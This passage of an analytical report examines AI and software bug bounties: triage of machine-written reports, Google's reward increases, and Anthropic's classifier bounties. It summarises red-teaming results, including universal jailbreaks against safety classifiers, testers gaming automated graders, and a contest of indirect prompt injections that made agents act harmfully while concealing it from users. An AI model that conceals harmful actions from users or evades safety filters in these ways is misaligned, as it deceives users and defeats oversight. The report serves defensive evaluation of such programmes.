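The judges also struggled to decide what was harmful. Sometimes the answer depended on why a user wanted the information, and some material that is illegal or taboo in one culture is acceptable in another. Some reports required legal knowledge, and others raised questions such as whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance.

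A tester who reported a jailbreak could not have known whether the model, the filter or the connection between them had failed. The model, OLMo, worked with a separate filter, WildGuard, which was supposed to stop harmful requests. While processing the reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected the two more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow, rather than inserting a refusal itself.

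Some of the most useful reports concerned problems other than jailbreaks. A participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and that its documentation could be read as supporting that use. The institute changed the documentation to rule it out. The change was easy to make and might warn a careful lawyer, but it doesn't stop the model from giving legal advice.

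### Why programmes reject reports

In November 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models could tell accepted vulnerability reports from rejected ones. They collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports from 316 programmes, of which companies had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400.

They sorted the reasons for rejection into 15 categories, but only for reports of "information disclosure", in which a system reveals something it shouldn't. This was the most common type of flaw, at 9.4% of the collection. Besides duplicates and spam, the categories include faults in another company's software, results nobody could reproduce, scope violations, risks too small to act on and features that work as intended. For example, a report that a website reveals its software version may be accurate, but the disclosure may be harmless. Many of these reporters had presumably seen something real without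 understanding why it didn't matter.

| Method | Reports tested | Overall accuracy | Rejected reports it caught |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | Test set of 1,989 | 82% | 28% |
| DeepSeek | Test set of 1,989 | 79% | 44% |
| RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on past decisions | Test set of 1,989 | 88% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | Information disclosure only | 78% | 29% |
| GPT-5 with similar past reports | Information disclosure only | 89% | 86% |

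The overall accuracy figures overstate how well the models filter reports. Since 86% of the reports were valid, a program that accepted every report would have been more accurate than GPT-5. GPT-5 missed most of the invalid reports, the main thing a filter needs to catch. The models had particular trouble with plausible reports that were out of scope, and with reports that relied on screenshots or video.

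GPT-5 did much better when Zheng and colleagues gave it up to three similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections. But human reviewers had accepted about 41% of the reports it then rejected. Giving it a list of the systems in scope, without past reports, lowered its accuracy to 70%, perhaps because a list of web addresses contains little information about what makes a report invalid.

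The study also raises doubts about the human reviewers. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation score did better in 60% of the pairs and worse in 25%, and the two reporters had equal scores in the rest. This may be favouritism, but having a report accepted also raises the reporter's score, and experienced reporters may choose better targets. In one pair, both reports described a weakness that lets an attacker trick visitors into clicking on something hidden. One company fixed it, while the other said its site allowed no sensitive action, a difference that could justify both decisions.

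The collection also covers only published reports, so it probably contains far fewer bad ones than a reviewer sees. At curl in 2025, more than 95% of submissions turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

### The flood of machine-written reports

In May 2025 Stenberg said that machine-written reports were overwhelming curl and that he had yet to see a valid security report made with AI help. In the same statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), he announced that every reporter would have to say whether they had used AI, and that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. According to the Linux news site LWN, the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned reporters could return the next day under a new name.

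The curl bug bounty produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000 between April 2019 and January 2026, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). But the share of submissions that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% in earlier years to under 5% in 2025. Stenberg blamed AI slop, worse work by humans, and reporters who exaggerated minor faults but didn't help to fix them. He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for invented reports.

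Stenberg knew of more than 100 good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026). Curl's experience was unusual. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to comparable projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly, and Stenberg couldn't say exactly why curl had suffered more.

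Curl also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but Stenberg (2026) soon called this a mistake in *curl security moves again*. On GitHub the team couldn't publish rejected reports, label slop or discuss a reporter privately within a report. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. The flood of reports had subsided substantially by then, though Stenberg thought the move might have put some people off.

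The reports then improved. In April, Stenberg announced a new era with "No more AI slop" in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Nearly every report now involved AI, but most were very good, according to passages quoted by the feed reader Flus. A summary of the post on daily.dev, a developer news site, says the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to about 15–16%. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". If he is right, ending the bounty may explain the lull in February but not the better reports that followed.

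Better reports still take time to read, and by April curl was receiving them at a little over double the 2025 rate, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, noted. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) described the break as a great relief, and several other open-source projects also took time off. He didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited, but thought it unlikely.

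Since 26 October curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and keeps only more serious ones private. Over 90% of recent submissions had fallen below the threshold for private handling. The maintainers hope outsiders will help assess the reports and fix the flaws. Stenberg admits that attackers will have slightly more time to exploit them. That seems a reasonable risk for minor bugs in a data-transfer tool, but an AI company could not safely ask people to report working jailbreaks for dangerous subjects in public.

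On 5 November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was wrong and suggested a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for low-severity flaws, which partly explains why they confirmed so few. But they can't ignore such tools, because in September an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years.

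Within a year, curl's problem changed from reports of invented flaws to reports of real but trivial ones, which a filter for false reports does little to stop.

### Filters and the newcomers they exclude

*Reputation scores* let reviewers read reports from proven reporters first. For its commercial clients, Bugcrowd filters submissions by the reporter's past success, and McGregor and colleagues recommend something similar for AI flaws. Stenberg found HackerOne's reputation system insufficient for curl. A strict cut-off shuts out every first-time reporter, and most of the reports curl receives come from people who have never sent it one before. It also treats early mistakes harshly, since a beginner whose first report is closed as "Not Applicable" starts with a score of minus five. If the cut-off is lenient enough to admit new accounts, it also admits banned reporters who return under new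 names.

*Entry tests* require people to show some skill before they submit anything. Even a practical exercise discourages someone who has stumbled on a single flaw and doesn't want to spend a day qualifying to report it. People who read English slowly may also fail a timed test. A limit on how many reports a new account can send, which Stenberg lists as a useful feature, would be gentler. It would delay a newcomer with several findings but wouldn't keep out someone with one urgent warning.

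*Deposits* make bad reports expensive. If a programme pays $500 for a valid report and keeps a $50 deposit for an invalid one, sending a report loses money on average unless it has at least a 9% chance of being valid. That would deter people who send hundreds of guesses, but not a beginner who believes what a model has told them. Deposits also exclude students with little money and people who can't easily pay across borders. Stenberg rejected an entry fee for curl, partly because it would keep out some people with legitimate findings and because collecting money internationally and handling complaints would create more work.

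*Required proofs of concept* are probably the best general filter, because they test the claim rather than the person. A reviewer can run a script in minutes, whereas a long argument may take hours to disprove. The requirement excludes people who notice a problem but can't program, such as a nurse who sees a chatbot give dangerous advice about doses. For AI flaws, a programme could accept a saved conversation instead. The requirement also excludes careful testers who don't want to make a model produce dangerous instructions just to prove that it can. It doesn't filter out trivial flaws, since Anthropic's scanner supplied reproducers for its 45 findings too.

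*Quality bonuses*, such as those in OpenAI's security programme, reward clear and complete reports. They leave submission open to everyone, but if the basic reward stays the same, they don't stop people from sending guesses. They also favour testers who write well and know what reviewers want, so a newcomer who finds a serious flaw but writes poor English may earn less. Programmes should not mistake length for quality, as Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are nearly always too long.

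*Automated triage* saves the most reading but can reject reports that no human has read. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid, and filters them using GPT-5 with similar past reports. If the model performed as well as it did in the study by Zheng and colleagues, reviewers would read only about 181 reports, including 45 valid ones, and miss the other five valid reports. Those five might well come from newcomers who wrote too little or relied on a screenshot, or from people who had found a kind of flaw unlike any in past reports. A programme could reduce this risk by using the model only to decide which reports to read first, and by having a person check a random sample of those ranked lowest.

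## Whether paying for findings reduces harm

A bounty can reduce harm only if it brings in more or better reports than the company would have received without it, the company fixes the flaws, and the fixes keep working. Even then, nobody is safer unless an attacker would otherwise have found and used one of those flaws. Researchers have measured how rewards affect reports of software bugs, but they know much less about the other conditions, especially for AI.

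### When Google raised its rewards

In July 2024 Google raised its main bounty programme's rewards, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most important services, which it calls Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important services stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used Google's private records to compare the bugs reported before and after the change. All the researchers list Google Research as an affiliation, so they had unusually good data but weren't independent of the company.

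The study covers security vulnerabilities that outsiders reported between January 2023 and December 2024. Removing duplicates and anything that came from special grants or in-person events left 957 bugs from 487 researchers. The comparison group was two other Google programmes, one for abuse and one for open-source software, whose reward tables had not changed. Those two received 367 bugs from 199 researchers, and very few people moved between programmes.

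The main programme received about 35 bugs a month before rewards increased and about 48 a month in the six months afterwards, a rise of roughly 37%. The number received by the comparison programmes rose by 11%. The 37% rise is hard to attribute to chance, but it could partly reflect an existing trend, so Wang and colleagues looked for a sudden jump in July 2024. They estimated a jump of ten bugs a month, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of eight to a rise of 28. They concluded that they had no definitive evidence that the higher rewards had raised the total.

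The results were more striking for "high merit" reports, which Google's reviewers had marked as exceptionally good. These rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, or 211%, while the average reward for them rose from $5,064 to $13,017, or 157%. Economists describe such a response as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price:

211% ÷ 157% ≈ 1.34

An elasticity above 1 means reports grew proportionally more than rewards did. But the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 5.39, so the true response could be weak or very strong. The interval is wide because Google received few such reports, only 28 in six months, or 4.67 a month.

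| Type of bug | Rise in bugs per month | Rise in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 37% | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 55% | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 211% | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The row for severity probably matters most for harm, because severity describes what an attacker could do with the flaw, whereas merit describes the quality of the report. Google more than tripled its average payment for severe bugs and received about 50% more of them. The number of Tier 0 bugs reported was much more responsive to payment, with an elasticity of 7.24 and an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. It also jumped in July 2024 itself, which Wang and colleagues consider the closest thing they have to causal evidence. However, the increase was only three extra bugs a month.

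#### What else could explain the rise

People might have reported more bugs to Google because another company cut its rewards, because bug-hunting tools improved or because Google released code with more flaws. Wang and colleagues knew of no major change at competing programmes, but they couldn't check every competitor or the brokers who buy working attacks. They ended the study in 2024, before AI tools for bug hunting became popular.

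In October 2024, Google also split off a programme for its cloud products, and the publicity may have attracted reports. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs, the overall rise disappeared, but the rises in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained. This doesn't prove that the cloud launch caused the overall rise, because in December a large grant drew some of the best researchers away from the main programme.

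The elasticities also rely on a weak measure of price. Wang and colleagues used the average amount Google actually paid per bug, which depends partly on which bugs people find. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% even though the reward tables stayed the same, so some of the 157% rise for high-merit reports could reflect better finds or more generous reviewers.

#### Who responded to the money

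The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but Google attracted a small group of unusually productive ones, and people already in the programme found more of the valuable bugs. Hata, Guo and Babar had found a similar reliance on a minority in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017). Among 2,504 contributors to 82 programmes, about 60% had earned only one bounty, and the most active fifth had earned 64% of all bounties.

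Wang and colleagues couldn't tell where Google's productive newcomers came from. If the newcomers came from another company's programme, Google's users gained some protection while the other company's users lost some, so a rise in findings at one company can overstate the overall benefit.

Pay is only one of the things that keep hunters in a programme. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 159 hunters to rate 54 factors. The hunters rated rewards and learning as the most important benefits, and reputation as one of the least important. Their main complaint was poor communication, including slow replies and disputes over severity. A company that already pays reasonably might get more good reports by responding to them faster than by raising its maximum reward.

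The Google study counts security bugs, so it provides no direct evidence about jailbreaks. It also doesn't measure how much harm was avoided, or even how many bugs were fixed. Google accepts a report when a security engineer passes the bug to the team responsible for the product, which may not have fixed it yet.

### From reports to better AI safeguards

Anthropic has published more than most developers about what happened after people attacked its safeguards. Its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters covered by its model-safety bounty, have gone through several rounds of paid testing.

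*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part, and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and sent in 113 reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys. No report got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none got more than five answered with detail similar to an unprotected model's.

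This result is less impressive than it sounds because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and a filter that refuses so many requests will stop many attackers too. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it with automated attacks, not with the people who had attacked the prototype.

The best reports also exploited the grading more than they defeated the filter. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others collected points with very long answers. Anthropic was partly paying for high scores, which is a risk in any programme that grades answers automatically. One report did reveal a real fault, which looked like a universal jailbreak but came from an error in how Anthropic had installed the filter. A company can correct such an error much more reliably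 than a general weakness in a model.

#### The public demo

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of the system for a week in an eight-level challenge. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) puts the total effort at about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The four shared $55,000.

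Anthropic opened the demo without prizes and announced them on the third day. All the complete successes came after that. The prizes may have attracted more effort, but by then people had also had longer to study the system.

The demo tested only whether people could find flaws, since Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Participants also had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader gave them immediate feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough. A poisoner without expertise might have to try the instructions to find out.

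#### Did the fixes hold?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic later redesigned its filters after further testing revealed two general ways around them. The old filters examined prompts and answers separately, while the new ones judge each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic then reduced the computing power the new design needed. Testers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it drew answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

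| Version | Test queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Answers judged in context | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05% of queries, so Anthropic had not achieved this robustness by refusing many ordinary users.

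The result for the final version alone is weak evidence of improvement. At the old rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average in 198,000 queries, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer versions together provide stronger evidence, since testers found eight flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. This comparison is still imperfect, because the questions and payments changed between tests and the filters guarded different models.

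Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts working outside the bounty used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. The bounty participants had found none that made the model answer every question in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. So even if nobody wins a bounty, the system may still be vulnerable to someone with more skill or time.

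These tests show that a company can learn from attacks and build a stronger filter, but not that the bounty caused the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues don't trace each change to a paid report. Anthropic might have made the same changes after testing by its own staff or by the outside organisations that also examined the filters.

### Contests and the supply of flaws

Public contests produce far more attacks than bounties do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest for AI agents in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts made a model break a rule, and every model broke every kind of rule at least once.

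*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest that offered $40,000 in prizes. Over three weeks, 464 people tried to use prompt injections to make an agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply to the user. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Participants could see the whole conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually can't, so real success rates are probably lower.

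The prize money works out at less than $5 per successful attack, but the cost per separate flaw is higher. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could change a few words and have the same trick counted again. In a sample of 2,679 successes, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 near-copies of one template, all from the same person. That template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The number of successes is therefore a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses people found.

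Participants also kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate as attempts increased. If the models had only a few flaws and each success required a new one, successes should have become rarer. The models may have had very many flaws, or participants may have kept reusing the same ones. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because the organisers didn't fix any flaws during the contest.

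Contests may still help several companies at once. Of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, 44% to 81% also worked on each of the other models. The organisers gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models, and gave the full collection to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. A lab that receives an attack early can look for the weakness before someone uses it.

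Later models may be harder to attack even without contests. The same attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues don't attribute the drop to the contest, and Google may have trained the newer model differently for other reasons.

### Would attackers have found the same flaw?

A fix prevents harm only if an attacker would have used the flaw. Computer security researchers have studied this by measuring *rediscovery*, which happens when two people find the same flaw independently. If rediscovery is common, an attacker might have found the reported flaw within months. If it is rare, the company may be paying to fix a flaw that nobody else would have found.

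Two studies from 2017 gave different estimates of how often separate people find the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart for RAND, examined about 200 attacks on software flaws that their holders had kept secret. It estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 reported flaws in products such as web browsers and Android phones. It estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

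The rates probably differ because the two groups studied different kinds of flaw. Secret attacks may rely on obscure weaknesses, while thousands of people look for bugs in popular browsers. Neither study measured how often criminals find the same flaws as well-meaning researchers, which is the rate that matters most. Criminals don't usually announce their discoveries, so both estimates may be too low.

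It is unclear how far these figures apply to jailbreaks and prompt injections. There is a little evidence from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, where they identified five templates that worked across several scenarios with only minor changes. Nine people had used one of them, but each of the other four came from a single person. The most widely effective template was among those four, so only one of the 464 participants seems to have used it successfully in three weeks. Even the nine may not have found their technique independently, because they could all have learned it from the same place before the contest.

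#### When there are other ways in

Fixing a flaw that attackers would have rediscovered reduces harm less if they have plenty of others to choose from. Suppose a system has two flaws and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each. The attacker has a 19% chance of finding at least one, and fixing one flaw cuts this to 10%. If the system has 20 such flaws, fixing one cuts the attacker's chance only from 88% to 86%. To reduce that chance substantially, a bounty would have to remove many flaws or lead the company to a more general repair, such as Anthropic's redesign of its filters.

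Publishing a flaw can also make it much more dangerous than you would expect from its rediscovery rate. Bilge and Dumitras, cited by Hata and colleagues, found that attacks using a software flaw can become up to 100,000 times more frequent after disclosure. If a company fixes a reported flaw slowly, or not at all, people may end up worse off than if nobody had reported it, because each person who learns of the flaw could leak it.

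### What one fix might be worth

In a simple illustrative model, the value of paying for a finding is the chance that an attacker would have discovered the flaw, times the chance that the fix holds, times the harm the attacker would have done, minus the costs.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of malicious discovery, a 50% chance that the fix holds and a possible harm of $1,000,000. The reward, the repair and the time spent sorting poor reports cost $50,000 in all:

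0.3 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $50,000 = $100,000

If the fix has only a 5% chance of holding, the same finding loses money:

0.3 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 − $50,000 = −$35,000

With the other figures unchanged, the fix needs about a 17% chance of holding to break even.

The chance of discovery can change the answer just as easily. If the fix has a 50% chance of holding, the bounty has a value of $50,000 at a discovery rate of 20%, the top of the range in *Taking Stock*, but makes a loss of $21,500 at RAND's 5.7%. People who accept every other figure could therefore still disagree about whether the bounty was worthwhile, depending on which study they think more closely resembles jailbreaks.

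For the most serious dangers, the size of the harm matters more than almost anything else. If a flaw could lead to $100 million of harm, even a fix with a 5% chance of holding would be worth about $1.45 million. This supports paying for reports of universal jailbreaks in biology, even though nobody can promise a lasting fix, but not for reports of rude chatbot replies, which do almost no harm.

A company might pay too little for findings because most of the harm from a misused model falls on other people. In the calculation above, if the company would bear only a tenth of the $1,000,000, it would lose $35,000 by running the bounty, even with a 50% chance that the fix holds, while society would gain $100,000. Fear of lawsuits or new regulation may narrow this gap, but otherwise the company has a financial reason not to pay for some worthwhile findings.

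The formula leaves out the possibility that the company's own staff would have found the flaw soon anyway. If the chance of this is 50%, the expected benefit halves from $150,000 to $75,000, and the value after costs falls to $25,000. The formula also leaves out any harm from the testing itself, such as a leaked jailbreak. A company would have to estimate both before relying on the result.

### Objections to paying

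Critics of AI bounties worry that companies will respond with *narrow patches*, which block only the reported prompt. This serious problem is a reason to change what companies pay for and how they test repairs. A programme can reward methods that work across many questions, then check the repair with withheld prompts, as Transluce suggests. Anthropic's redesign did more than block a list of prompts, and the rate of high-risk flaws fell. The experts who later broke the intermediate version showed that even a broad repair can leave gaps.

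A bounty might also *train future attackers*. It gives people practice and a reason to improve, and some of them may later use the same skills to do harm. An automatic grader increases this risk because it shows beginners exactly when they have succeeded. But anyone can already practise on an ordinary chatbot or a downloaded model, so a malicious person has little need for a bounty. For most subjects, the extra training probably does little harm. For biological weapons, the risk is a good reason to vet participants and keep successful methods confidential.

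Organisers can also limit which successful attacks they publish. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of theirs, all of which worked on the open model Qwen but failed on every closed model they tested. This protected the closed models but gave less protection to people who run their own copies of Qwen.

Some hunters may hoard their findings, hoping for a higher reward or a richer buyer. Hata and colleagues asked seven active hunters about this. One said they could sell bugs on the black or grey market if someone paid enough, while four said they would sell to the software's makers. The sample is far too small to show how common either attitude is. Wang and colleagues note that brokers often offer far more than bounties do, but only for a narrow selection of flaws.

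The usual rule of rewarding only the first report probably does little to discourage waiting. If people rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws in a year, a hunter who waits a month has only about a 1% to 2% risk of losing the reward. Fast payment and partial awards are likely to work better because they give the hunter a definite reward sooner. One of the seven hunters said the size of the bounty mattered, but feeling appreciated by the company mattered more. People would also hoard flaws without bounties, and they have even less reason to report them if they have no legitimate buyer.

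A company might use a bounty to replace its own testers with outsiders, who are cheap because it doesn't pay them for the hours in which they find nothing. Hata and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the bounties for the Chromium and Mozilla browsers economical compared with hiring full-time security researchers. An executive could read that as a reason to hire fewer researchers.

The evidence from Anthropic suggests that relying on bounties alone would be a mistake. The experts who broke the two-stage filter completely were not part of the bounty, so a company that relied only on the bounty could have greatly overestimated the filter. Staff can also examine unreleased models and the code behind the filters, which outsiders normally can't see. Bounties make more sense as a way to find what staff have missed. It is uncertain how well they do this, because Wang and colleagues don't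 know how many of Google's high-value bugs its own engineers would have found.

Finally, critics can dismiss a bounty as public relations, because a company can announce a large reward, set a task that hardly anyone can complete and present the lack of winners as proof of safety. People also question who benefits from the work. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a Twitter user who accused Anthropic of having the community do its work "with no reward".

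A finding is still useful if it brings a company good publicity, and a company may need some benefit before it will fund a programme that mainly helps other people. But readers should be able to tell how hard the testers tried and what they were attacking. Anthropic published the hours spent, the prototype's 44% refusal rate and the universal jailbreak that beat its demo, all of which a pure advertisement would have left out.

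*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends that AI companies study how much their programmes help, since they may make a negligible difference. A company could do this by giving staff and paid outsiders the same number of hours to test the same system, and recording which serious flaws only the outsiders found. To learn how long repairs last, it could fix those flaws and ask a third group to attack the system three and six months later. To judge how much harm this prevented, the company would still have to estimate how many attackers would have used the flaws.
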